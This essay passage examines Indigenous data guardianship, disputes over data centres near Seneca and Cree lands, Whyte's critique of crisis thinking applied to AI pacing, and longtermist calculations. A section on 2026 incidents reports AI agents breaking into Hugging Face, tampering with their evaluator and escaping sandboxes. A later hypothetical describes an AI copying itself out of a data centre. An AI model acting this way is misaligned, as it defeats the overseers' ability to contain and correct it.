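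### The guardianship licence and its critics

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the data rather than its owner. Under its Kaitiakitanga License, it manages the data and the tools built from it according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and any benefit must return to the source of the data. A separate version, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, lets outsiders use its speech tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and users remain the guardians of any recordings they submit for processing.

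Te Hiku refuses to release Māori data openly, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data, so outsiders would gain from it first. *Power to the People* (2022) records that the community had to take deliberate steps to keep corporations from getting the recordings. Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters, though its small team can't respond to everyone, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023). Other institutions have set comparable terms. In an arrangement involving Te Hiku, the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) listed conditions for access to recordings, including that nobody should make money from it and that nobody should reuse the material except as agreed.

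Refusal has drawbacks, including for Māori. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* accepts that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own relatives, and so stop it being passed on. The licence also depends heavily on Te Hiku's judgement of other people's intentions.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, is more critical. When Te Hiku spoke out against Lionbridge, a global translation company, he replied that Māori had commercialised their own language for years, for example by charging for an online dictionary. He wrote that nobody had objected until a Māori-owned business was under threat. Te Hiku had an interest in keeping a competitor away from its field, so its arguments should be examined carefully. But Te Hiku is a charity that belongs to five tribes, and Lionbridge has no such obligations to Māori speakers. Taiuru evidently saw some value in the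 licence, since he later proposed five new ones based on it.

### Recordings beyond a community's reach

A licence binds only those who need permission to use the data. In September 2022, OpenAI launched Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that this audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in their ten days. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Te Hiku's language project asked where the Indigenous data had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to build a model from it and release that model openly. The redress promised in Article 11 might apply, but a people would first have to find out whose recordings OpenAI used.

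Some developers now consult the community before they release a model. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng used unrestricted funding from Google to build a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They built it from roughly 2,200 sentences recorded by one expert speaker. In February 2026, Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* described the voice as close to public release. By May, Keegan had chosen not to release it publicly and was discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians. His caution is understandable, because a synthetic voice can be made to say things its original speaker never said, even after her death.

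Large companies can accept some of these terms. In July 2026, Google announced better Māori pronunciation in its maps, and Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reports that Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, will be the first guardian of the word list. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which Google does not own the recordings and an Indigenous committee advises on how to govern them. As an adviser, the committee has less power than a guardian would, and the team was still working towards rules that would let Indigenous people decide on later uses.

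### The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the STAMP site

AI also needs land, water and electricity, which the peoples affected usually cannot withhold. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, which has about 1,200 members, belongs to the Haudenosaunee Confederacy. Its reservation in western New York borders a 1,250-acre industrial park called STAMP. Members of the Nation hunt and gather food and medicinal plants in the Big Woods, which lies between the reservation and the park.

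In early 2025, the Genesee County Economic Development Center, the agency that runs the park, chose the company Stream to build a data centre there. It would have covered 900,000 square feet, used 250 megawatts of power and cost $6.3 billion. WXXI News' *Lawsuit targets data center proposed for Genesee County industrial park* (2025) reports that Stream would create roughly 122 full-time jobs and sought $471.6 million in tax exemptions, or about $3.9 million per job.

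On 1 July 2025, the Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the agency, Stream and the local town. They argued that the agency had approved the subsidies based on general concepts, without the full environmental review that state law requires. Native News Online's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation and Sierra Club File Litigation Challenging Environmental Review Process* reports that the project is expected to use 10,000 gallons of water a day and 60,000 gallons of diesel a year. Chief Kenith Dale Jonathan said that the Nation had a duty to protect its land, plants, animals and waters for future generations, and that if the territory was damaged, "we will have no place to go".

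The Nation regards the project as an existential threat to its people and culture. In Bostrom's terms, the loss would be local rather than existential, and it is far from certain that one data centre would destroy a people's way of life. But the Nation has no other territory, so a mistaken decision about the Big Woods would be very hard to reverse.

The agency abandoned the project after the Nation sued. Stream then proposed a larger one, of 2.2 million square feet and about 500 megawatts, that would create around 120 jobs. In January 2026, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation declined the Nation's request to take charge of the environmental review. The agency will therefore lead the review again, and stands to collect between $76 million and $126 million in fees if its own board approves the project, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has ‘conflict of interest’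 in data center* (2026). A spokesman replied that any public body in charge of the review, including the state, would benefit from the project, which, if true, is a reason to appoint an independent reviewer.

By April the dispute was partly about noise. Stream promised to leave the wetlands unharmed, and the projected noise was 45 decibels, about as loud as a conversation. Grandell Hallett Logan, a spokesman for the Nation, told BTPM NPR in *Local opposition voices concern over STAMP's planned data center* (2026) that the sound would continue day and night and that even a small noise in the forest scares off animals. A decibel limit designed for human neighbours would not resolve the Nation's complaint, which is partly about the effect on deer.

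On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a one-year pause on data-centre construction in New York. Truthout's *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* points out that the pause still does not give Native nations a right to consultation. The Nation's lawsuit had a similar limit. It helped to stop one project, but the law it relied on requires officials to study a project's effects, and after a proper study they may still approve the project over the Nation's objections.

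### Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation and Wonder Valley

Wonder Valley in northern Alberta would be much larger. On 9 December 2024, the Municipal District of Greenview announced that the investor Kevin O'Leary planned to build the world's largest AI data-centre park there, at a cost of C$70 billion. Sheldon Sunshine, chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, said he learned of the plan from the press release. The province had transferred the site, formerly public land, to the municipality in 2021 over the Nation's objections. In January 2025, Sunshine sent the province a cease-and-desist letter. Appel reported in *First Nation says it wasn't consulted on celebrity businessman's proposed data centre* that the Nation's members have traplines in the area and rely on water from the Smoky River.

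The site is about 130 kilometres from the reserve, so the dispute depends partly on how far the Nation's rights extend. The Nation argues that they cover the whole territory of Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement with the Crown. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult First Nations about decisions that may affect such rights. This duty is narrower than free, prior and informed consent and usually does not include a veto.

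The first court case concerns a provincial licence that lets the municipality take six million cubic metres of water from the river. The Nation applied for judicial review in 2025 because nobody had consulted it. O'Leary's company asked the court to throw the case out, but Justice P.K. Johal refused in August 2026. He found that the company's connection to the licence was "contingent and speculative", and he also refused to let it join the case. In APTN News' *Canadian tribe claims victory in first battle* (2026), Sunshine accuses the province of using the municipality to evade its duties to First Nations. Whether or not he is right, the municipality's hold on the licence helped keep the company out of the case. The company says it has consulted the Nation and other communities in good faith from the beginning.

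The Nation filed two more cases in September and October 2026. In the first, it challenges the province's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment. In the second, it objects that it had only 15 working days to respond to the project plans. Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, defends the exemption, arguing that data centres and gas-fired power stations are known technologies with foreseeable effects, according to Head Topics' *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation Sues Alberta Over Wonder Valley Data Centre*.

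The planned size of the project makes his argument less convincing. At its full capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, Wonder Valley would use:

Per day: 7.5 GW × 24 hours = 180 gigawatt-hours
Per year: 180 × 365 = 65,700 gigawatt-hours
Share of Alberta's total consumption in 2025: 65,700 ÷ 90,300 ≈ 73 per cent

Engineers may understand a gas turbine well without knowing how so many turbines would affect one stretch of forest during a drought.

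The Nation's own figures also need care. It commissioned a preliminary analysis from Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, who estimated that the site would emit about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 4 per cent of Canada's total. MeteoWeb's *Il mega data center Wonder Valley* (2026) reports his figure of 18 gigawatts and compares it with Alberta's record electricity demand of 12.8 gigawatts. The comparison looks mistaken, because the 18 gigawatts probably refers to the energy in the gas, of which a power station turns only about 40 per cent into electricity. The site's electricity demand would then be the planned 7.5 gigawatts, or 59 per cent of the record. The estimate of heat is less affected, since nearly all the energy in the fuel ends up as heat. Sunshine fears that this heat could raise local temperatures by several degrees in a region that already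 has drought and wildfires. The total alone is not enough to tell whether he is right, because the effect depends on where the heat goes, which an impact assessment could examine.

As of November 2026, the water case was due to be heard in December, and the Nation had asked the federal government to order its own assessment. Head Topics' *O'Leary Digital Wonder Valley Faces Scrutiny Over Data Centre Policies* reports that the company promised to cooperate if the government agreed.

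In court, both nations raised arguments about environmental review, consultation and treaty rights that would be much the same against a steel mill. A judge can therefore rule on them without deciding whether advanced AI is dangerous. But a company could satisfy all these objections and still train a dangerous model on the site.

### Official measures and a community's own data centre

Governments and UN bodies have recommended Indigenous participation in AI more than they have required it. Khan's *Beyond Human-Centered AI* summarises a 2023 UNESCO report on AI and Indigenous peoples in Latin America and the Caribbean as arguing that AI can respect human rights only if it includes Indigenous perspectives. The report is advice to states, so an Indigenous people could not use it to stop a project.

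New Zealand had no dedicated AI law in 2023. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) explains that any regulation would need to meet the Crown's obligations under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, its 1840 treaty with Māori, and take account of a Supreme Court finding that tikanga is part of the common law. In August 2026, the government was drafting guidance on AI for schools. Ripeka Lessels, president of the teachers' union, said the government had not yet sat down with Māori to find out what they thought. The education minister, Erica Stanford, promised to develop the guidance with the government's treaty partners, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Me rongo te reo o ngā kura Māori i ngā aratohu* (2026). If that happens only after officials have settled the main points, the consultation will be hard to describe as prior.

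The measures on data centres are firmer but mention Indigenous peoples less. Alberta has moved the regulation of centres of 10 megawatts or more to its utilities commission and introduced rules on noise, light, water and waste heat. These changes may give the Smoky River some protection, but they don't give the Sturgeon Lake Cree the power to decide. The Seminole Nation in Oklahoma passed its own moratorium on data centres in March 2026, four months before New York's pause.

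Other communities want a data centre if they control it. In 2025, the Wiikwemkoong First Nation in Ontario, which has about 4,000 people, installed one roughly the size of a single-car garage. Fans cool its four racks of servers, so it needs no cooling water. It stores recordings of Anishinaabe speakers, along with health and administrative records, and the community has been moving its files there from a Microsoft centre in Toronto. Chief Tim Ominika told AP in *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* that the aim was "ownership, access, control and possession" of the community's information.

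The system also stores security-camera footage and supports a network of surveillance cameras and a fleet of drones. Local control keeps this material away from outside companies, but it does not protect residents from their own leaders. Ominika would not tell AP how much the community was spending. Residents would need to know the cost, and who can watch the footage, before they could give informed consent to the project.

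## Urgency, consent and the pace of AI development

The Sturgeon Lake Cree complain that they had only 15 working days to respond to the plans for Wonder Valley. Companies that want to build quickly benefit from short deadlines. But people who fear AI also say there is little time, because they want to stop dangerous systems before anyone loses control of them. Whyte, who has studied what such claims have meant for Indigenous peoples, argues that people who believe a danger is new and pressing find it easier to excuse the harm they do to others.

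### How a crisis can excuse harm

In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), Whyte gives the example of the nineteenth-century trade in guano (seabird droppings). Intensive farming had damaged soils in parts of Europe and North America, and guano could restore them. Colonial powers forced Chinese labourers and others to extract it in South America under terrible conditions. An 1856 US law let Americans seize any guano island that no other government lawfully controlled. The soil crisis was real, but in other cases only the colonisers perceived a crisis, as when missionaries broke up Native families to save their souls. Whyte's argument covers both kinds of case, so it doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary and can't be used to show that it is.

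Whyte uses the term "crisis epistemology" for a way of knowing the world in which people experience the present as new and expect something terrible to happen soon. They assume that the danger is unprecedented, so they think the past has few useful lessons. They also assume that it is urgent, so they think they must act quickly and accept some harm to others as unfortunate.

Whyte's main examples of the assumption of novelty come from climate change. Coastal erosion is forcing some Indigenous communities in the Arctic, the Pacific Northwest and the Gulf of Mexico to move, and journalists, scientists and politicians have described their resettlement as a first for the United States. Erosion may be a new reason to move people, but the country has moved Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century, partly through tax codes, mortgages and leases. Those peoples learned a great deal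 about what goes wrong, but planners who think the problem is new have no reason to ask them.

Urgency works differently, because it lets people admit the harm and go ahead anyway. In the 1950s, The Dalles dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Native fishery. Americans built many dams then because they believed the country needed power and irrigation to counter the Soviet Union. One senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation", by which he meant the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew".

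Some climate projects have followed the same pattern. In the 1990s, a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority set up a eucalyptus plantation on Mount Elgon to offset emissions from Dutch energy companies. Whyte quotes Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who report that the authority violently expelled the Indigenous Benet people after the area became a national park, and that rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. In British Columbia, the Site C dam will crowd out renewable energy projects that some First Nations were building for themselves. Jonathan Logan of the campaign group Extinction Rebellion said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." Whyte asks what better environmental future such projects offer the people they displace.

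Good intentions do not prevent this. After a 1928 report declared an emergency over poverty among Native Americans, the federal official John Collier tried to help tribes by giving them corporate forms of government that could lease land and make deals with extractive industries. Whyte calls Collier a complicated figure who supported Native cultures and sovereignty, but the policy often weakened older forms of government and divided elected officials from other citizens. Whyte connects the policy with an Anishinaabe story in which newcomers may show "the face of kinship" to hide the face of death.

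Whyte chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how often claims of crisis lead to harm. He also leaves out emergencies in which people died because officials waited too long.

### Acting through existing bonds

Whyte contrasts crisis epistemology with an epistemology of coordination, which he finds in several Indigenous traditions. People who think this way expect constant change, some of it sudden and drastic, and judge their situation by the state of their relationships, as when they tell time by kinship. Members of a society who are used to caring for one another, returning favours and asking consent can respond to trouble together, but without those habits some of them will protect themselves at other people's expense.

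He takes one illustration from Basil Johnston, who recorded an Anishinaabe story about animals that once worked for humans without complaint. The humans abused them until the animals held a great meeting, chaired by the bear, to win their freedom. Humans could not survive without the animals, so they faced an ecological crisis. Because they had caused it by mistreating their partners, a better technique for catching animals would not have solved it.

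A more practical example comes from the mid-twentieth century, when the United States relocated many Native families to large cities. Whyte draws on the scholars Mishuana Goeman and Susan Lobo, who describe households run by "urban clan mothers". These households gave newcomers food, a bed, health advice and transport, and kept them in touch with their homelands. A family that arrived with nothing could get help immediately because somebody had kept up the relationships beforehand. The network also included people from different tribal nations, which the designers of the relocation policy had not expected.

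Whyte holds that people who follow an epistemology of coordination do not trade relationships for speed, though he accepts that ecological damage may continue while people repair their relationships. He denies that coordination is an ultimate solution, and he quotes Mary Arquette, who writes that the Haudenosaunee over-hunted beavers during the fur trade and that their communities may never recover from it. In an interview with Grist, he says that societies have already passed "relational tipping points", after which most climate solutions threaten the communities that have lost the most.

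### Extending the argument to AI

Whyte does not discuss AI in the chapter, so applying crisis epistemology to the AI decisions of 2026 goes beyond his own cases, though he thinks his ideas are "possibly relevant to other crises". *Endgame Philosophy* comes closest to connecting his ideas with AI, citing him against Bostrom's claim that existential risks of human origin began with nuclear weapons in 1945. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* applies decolonial theory to apocalyptic ideas about AI and treats them as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance.

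The case of coastal erosion suggests that people can respond to a new danger in familiar ways. Bostrom is right that nobody could have killed all of humanity in 1850, and an AI system that helps design its own successor has no close precedent. But governments have often hurried to build something because a rival might build it first, and have often left a few communities to suffer the harm.

### Incidents, pauses and proposals in 2026

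In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

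The same month, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures in one version. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too quickly for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

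On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress throughout the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough because safety work also needed time to catch up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also warned that within six to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers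 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Later in September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses but had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

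On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

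Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, postponing the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying no safety incident had caused the delay. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed a flexible limit on how far a superintelligent system could exceed human intelligence.

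### The need to build first

Amodei has never called for a complete halt. He writes in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Trump put it more bluntly when he rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

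This is the appeal to urgency that most resembles Whyte's historical cases. During the Cold War, fear of a rival led the United States to build dams that flooded Seneca land and other places. Today the Tonawanda Seneca are fighting a data centre on their border. The cases are alike mainly in who bears the harm, but an official who believes the country must win a race will find it easier to treat a hunting ground as a reasonable sacrifice.

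Whyte's argument doesn't establish whether the race is real. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. It puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not learn from American work. Chinese companies save effort by studying or copying American models. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their rivals would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it.

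These estimates are uncertain and cover only modest delays. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, and then a serious attempt to reach an agreement with China. On either view, rivalry alone does not mean that a government lacks time to consult the people who live near a proposed data centre.

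Another argument for speed is that it could save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and other people will die if cures come late. Someone who believes in relational duties can't dismiss these deaths, because the sick have relatives too. Yet their need for a cure does not explain why one particular people should give up its river. A company could look for another site, or offer terms the people might freely accept.

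Whyte's argument thus supports slower development where speed is the reason for going ahead without consent, but not slowness for its own sake. A company could halve the speed of its research and still take water from the Smoky River. Amodei wants to use the extra time for testing, aligning models with human values and studying how they work. These are good uses, but none of them gives a community such as the Sturgeon Lake Cree a say in what companies build. OpenAI's 11 days were long enough to repair software but far too short to build trust with anyone outside the company.

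### The need to stop in time, and emergency powers

Some politicians who want to stop AI make both of the assumptions that Whyte criticises. Senator Bernie Sanders has called AI an "unprecedented threat" and a "national emergency", according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. In Whyte's cases, however, somebody used a crisis to take land, labour or children from people who had not caused it. A pause in AI training takes none of these, mostly burdens the companies whose systems created the danger, and is fairly easy to reverse. Whyte's argument therefore gives little reason to oppose a pause, even when its supporters talk constantly of emergency.

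The powers governments might use to impose a pause need more scrutiny. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make superintelligence permanently illegal. The bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computer operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

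A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Both bills were still in committee in late November.

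Few Native nations are likely to own such a system, but some may depend on one. Suppose a tribal college adapts a large open model to teach an endangered language. If the original training exceeded 10²⁵ operations, Sanders's pause could stop the college from improving its teaching tool, even though the college had done nothing dangerous. The pause would last until officials finished their work, so the college could not know when it would end. Legislators could largely solve this problem by exempting low-risk uses and setting a date by which Congress had to renew the pause, but they would first have to ask who depended on the models.

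Haste may also have weakened the Kill Switch Act. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Before issuing an order, Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group announced in October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies among those the group will work with. The list does not mention Native governments. Under the Great Law, by contrast, a matter that threatens "utter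 ruin" goes to the people as a whole.

People can also use warnings about safety to protect their own power, as Whyte would expect. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These suspicions do not show that the danger is false, but they are a good reason to let people with no stake in the leading companies help write the rules. Whyte's argument counts against emergency powers that are open-ended or designed without the people they affect, but not against every power to shut down a dangerous machine.

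### When there is no time to ask

Suppose an AI system starts to copy itself out of a First Nation's data centre, which also stores the nation's health records. Officials believe they have six hours to cut the power, but the council would need a week to gather its members and agree. If officials wait for that agreement to protect the relationship, the system escapes and may harm the First Nation and everyone else. Most members of the First Nation would probably want the officials to cut the power without waiting.

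This is a serious problem for Whyte's standard, because rebuilding trust can take years. A climate plan can sometimes still work after a delay that long, but Amodei's warning about agents was about a period beginning in March 2027. He also complains that legislation is too slow, and repairing a broken treaty relationship takes longer than passing a law in most legislatures. If the danger is as close as he thinks, requiring consent before every protective measure could lead to many deaths.

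The best reply is that trust has to exist before the emergency. The urban clan mothers could help new arrivals at once because their homes were already open. In the same way, the First Nation and the government could agree in advance who may order a shutdown, what they may disconnect, how the health records will stay available and who will review the decision afterwards. Officials could then act within six hours with the council's consent, which would be better informed because members would have had time to ask questions.

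A few proposals made in 2026 would leave room for such agreements. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for governments to have tools for a slowdown before they need them, though the coordination it describes is between companies and states rather than through bonds of care and reciprocity. Amodei's November essay suggests a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. That is several times as long as the Sturgeon Lake Cree had to respond to the plans for Wonder Valley. Regulators could use part of the waiting period to consult people outside the industry, although Amodei does not seem to have proposed this.

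But the reply does not help when an emergency comes before trust has been built. Alberta and the Sturgeon Lake Cree are opponents in court, and they are unlikely to trust each other by March. In such a case, officials may have to act without consent. They should then do no more than the danger requires, place the burden on the companies responsible wherever they can, and restore what they took. They should also admit that they imposed the loss, unlike the senator at Celilo Falls, who called the loss there a donation.

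The objection is much weaker when the protective measure is simply to stop. A government does not need a people's consent to stop a company from exposing them to danger. The company does need their consent, and its own schedule may be what leaves too little time to seek it. Amodei (2026) comes close to accepting this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. In September he thought that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". No single company can gain all of that time while its rivals keep going, which is why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments involved. Even two years would be little time to repair relationships that took generations to break, but it would be enough to negotiate some shutdown agreements and to ask communities about data centres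 before approving them.

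## Weighing the same AI risk by each method

A regulator who consults a community about a proposed data centre must decide how much a refusal should count, especially if the developer says the project will help prevent human extinction. Longtermists and Indigenous thinkers would both tell the regulator to look far ahead. Since 2022, some writers have taken this as deep agreement, while others have presented the two approaches as opposites. A case with numbers makes it easier to see where the approaches disagree.

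### Forerunner or opposite

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill cites the Haudenosaunee to show that concern for future generations is common sense in many traditions. He quotes the Great Law's instruction to keep the coming generations in view, and separately attributes the number seven to Lyons. This is more careful than many popular accounts, which attribute the number to the Law. But his quotation ends before the phrase "of the future Nation", which specifies whose unborn the Law means.

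The omission matters because MacAskill goes on to compare future people to strangers. He accepts that people may give extra weight to their family, friends and fellow citizens, then asks the reader to imagine discovering Atlantis, a civilisation on the seabed that our waste has been poisoning. We would have no special relationship with the Atlanteans and no past favours to repay, but we should still consider how we affect them. He writes that the future "is like Atlantis". For Lyons and Watene, future people are relatives, and a chief who thought of the seventh generation as strangers would have misunderstood his role.

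The Great Law therefore supports MacAskill's first premise, that future people count, but not his further claim that their number matters morally. That claim gives great weight to the 80 trillion people who would follow us if humanity lasted a million years at its present size. A review in Time blurs this difference by calling the seventh-generation approach "a great example" of the thinking at the core of MacAskill's book.

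Christopher MacDonald, a translator, takes the opposite view in *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) ‘Longtermism’* (2023). He first hoped that longtermism would be an updated version of the Haudenosaunee teaching, but changed his mind within minutes. He believes the teaching was mainly about "activating bonds of kinship", which led to sustainable decisions. He complains that longtermists attach hypothetical values to hypothetical lives until the problems of 8 billion living people look trivial.

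MacDonald's account is slanted, as he warns it will be. He says longtermists measure value in money, but Greaves and MacAskill count lives and welfare. He quotes no Haudenosaunee speaker and introduces part of his own interpretation with "I like to believe". He imagines asking descendants for advice, and their answers, that people drive too much and that he should beware of longtermists, roughly match what he already thought. The essay is therefore weak evidence of what Haudenosaunee people think. His best point is that a wealthy few would rearrange the world for the sake of the future, while other people would suffer the displacement and famine.

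Lucía Muñoz-Sueiro's entry in a University of Copenhagen glossary, *‘Longtermism’*, compares longtermism with other ways of thinking about time. She first heard of the idea at a gathering of basket weavers in Spain, where a member of the Long Now Foundation urged them to be good ancestors. The foundation is building a clock inside a Texas mountain that should run for 10,000 years. Muñoz-Sueiro offers Indigenous ideas of time as an alternative, using the example of the Ifugao people of the Philippines, who grow *tinawon* rice on a time frame that does not depend on clocks or economic calculation.

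The example shows that people can experience time differently, but it gives little help in deciding what to do about a dangerous technology. Muñoz-Sueiro also treats the foundation and longtermists as one group. The foundation dates from 1996, about 20 years before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", and building a very slow clock does not require calculating anyone's expected welfare.

In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?* (2024), the philosopher Michelle Bastian criticises the same clock in more detail. The clock's main funder is Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and its initial budget was $42 million. Bastian calculates that an Amazon delivery driver on 2022 wages would need at least 1,346 years to earn that much. She calls such projects "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because a display of concern for the distant future can distract people from exploitation in the present.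 She draws on Whyte's idea of kinship time to argue that the length of a person's time horizon matters less than the relationships it supports. An AI developer that paid for research to protect people in the year 3000 while it damaged a river would fit her description of chronowashing.

In *Dreaming in millennia*, a 2026 essay for the research centre global dis:connect, Roland Wenzlhuemer criticises longtermist arithmetic by comparing it to the Drake equation. That equation estimates the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, most of them unknown. Only the multiplication makes the answer look precise. This is a fair warning, but he exaggerates when he says that a child who would have died of malaria is almost worthless in the longtermist calculation. The calculation counts her as much as anyone else, but she is outweighed by the much larger number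 of future people.

Wenzlhuemer makes no comparison with Indigenous thought. He concludes that we should attend urgently to people and problems "in the here and now". A chief who followed Lyons would also have to consider future generations, so someone can reject longtermist arithmetic without being any closer to a Haudenosaunee view of the future.

### One data centre and two horizons

Suppose a developer plans a data centre that would damage the water of a First Nation of 5,000 people. Unlike the companies in most real disputes, it also claims that its safety research there would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. That is ten times the reduction Greaves and MacAskill estimated for $1 billion of well-directed spending on AI safety. But suppose for now that the developer is right.

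On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the expected gain is:

10⁻⁴ × 10²⁴ = 10²⁰ lives

Now count only people who are alive today or will be born in the next 175 years, which is seven generations of 25 years. About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to the UN estimate in wallstreet-online's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists the UN's projected births for each year to 2100. By then they will have fallen to about 110 million a year, and 105 million is a reasonable guess for the century after that:

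People alive in 2026: 8.3 billion
Births from 2027 to 2100: 9.3 billion
Births from 2101 to 2201: 101 × 105 million ≈ 10.6 billion
Total: about 28 billion
Expected gain: 10⁻⁴ × 28 billion = 2.8 million lives

The guess about the twenty-second century makes little difference. Even if all births stopped in 2100, the gain would be about 1.8 million. The total somewhat favors the developer because it assumes immediate extinction. A later catastrophe would kill fewer of the 28 billion, since many would already have lived out their lives.

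The developer might instead claim a reduction of only 10⁻¹⁵, or one chance in a quadrillion. The table gives the expected lives saved under each claim. Its lower estimate of the future population, which Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* places at the conservative end of the range, is 10¹⁴ people, or about 10,000 for every person alive today.

| People counted | Number | Risk falls by 0.01 percentage points | Risk falls by 10⁻¹⁵ |
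|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in 2026 | 8.3 billion | 830,000 | 0.000008 |
| Alive in 2026 or born by 2201 | 28 billion | 2.8 million | 0.000028 |
| Lower longtermist estimate | 10¹⁴ | 10 billion | 0.1 |
| Main longtermist estimate | 10²⁴ | 10²⁰ | 1 billion |

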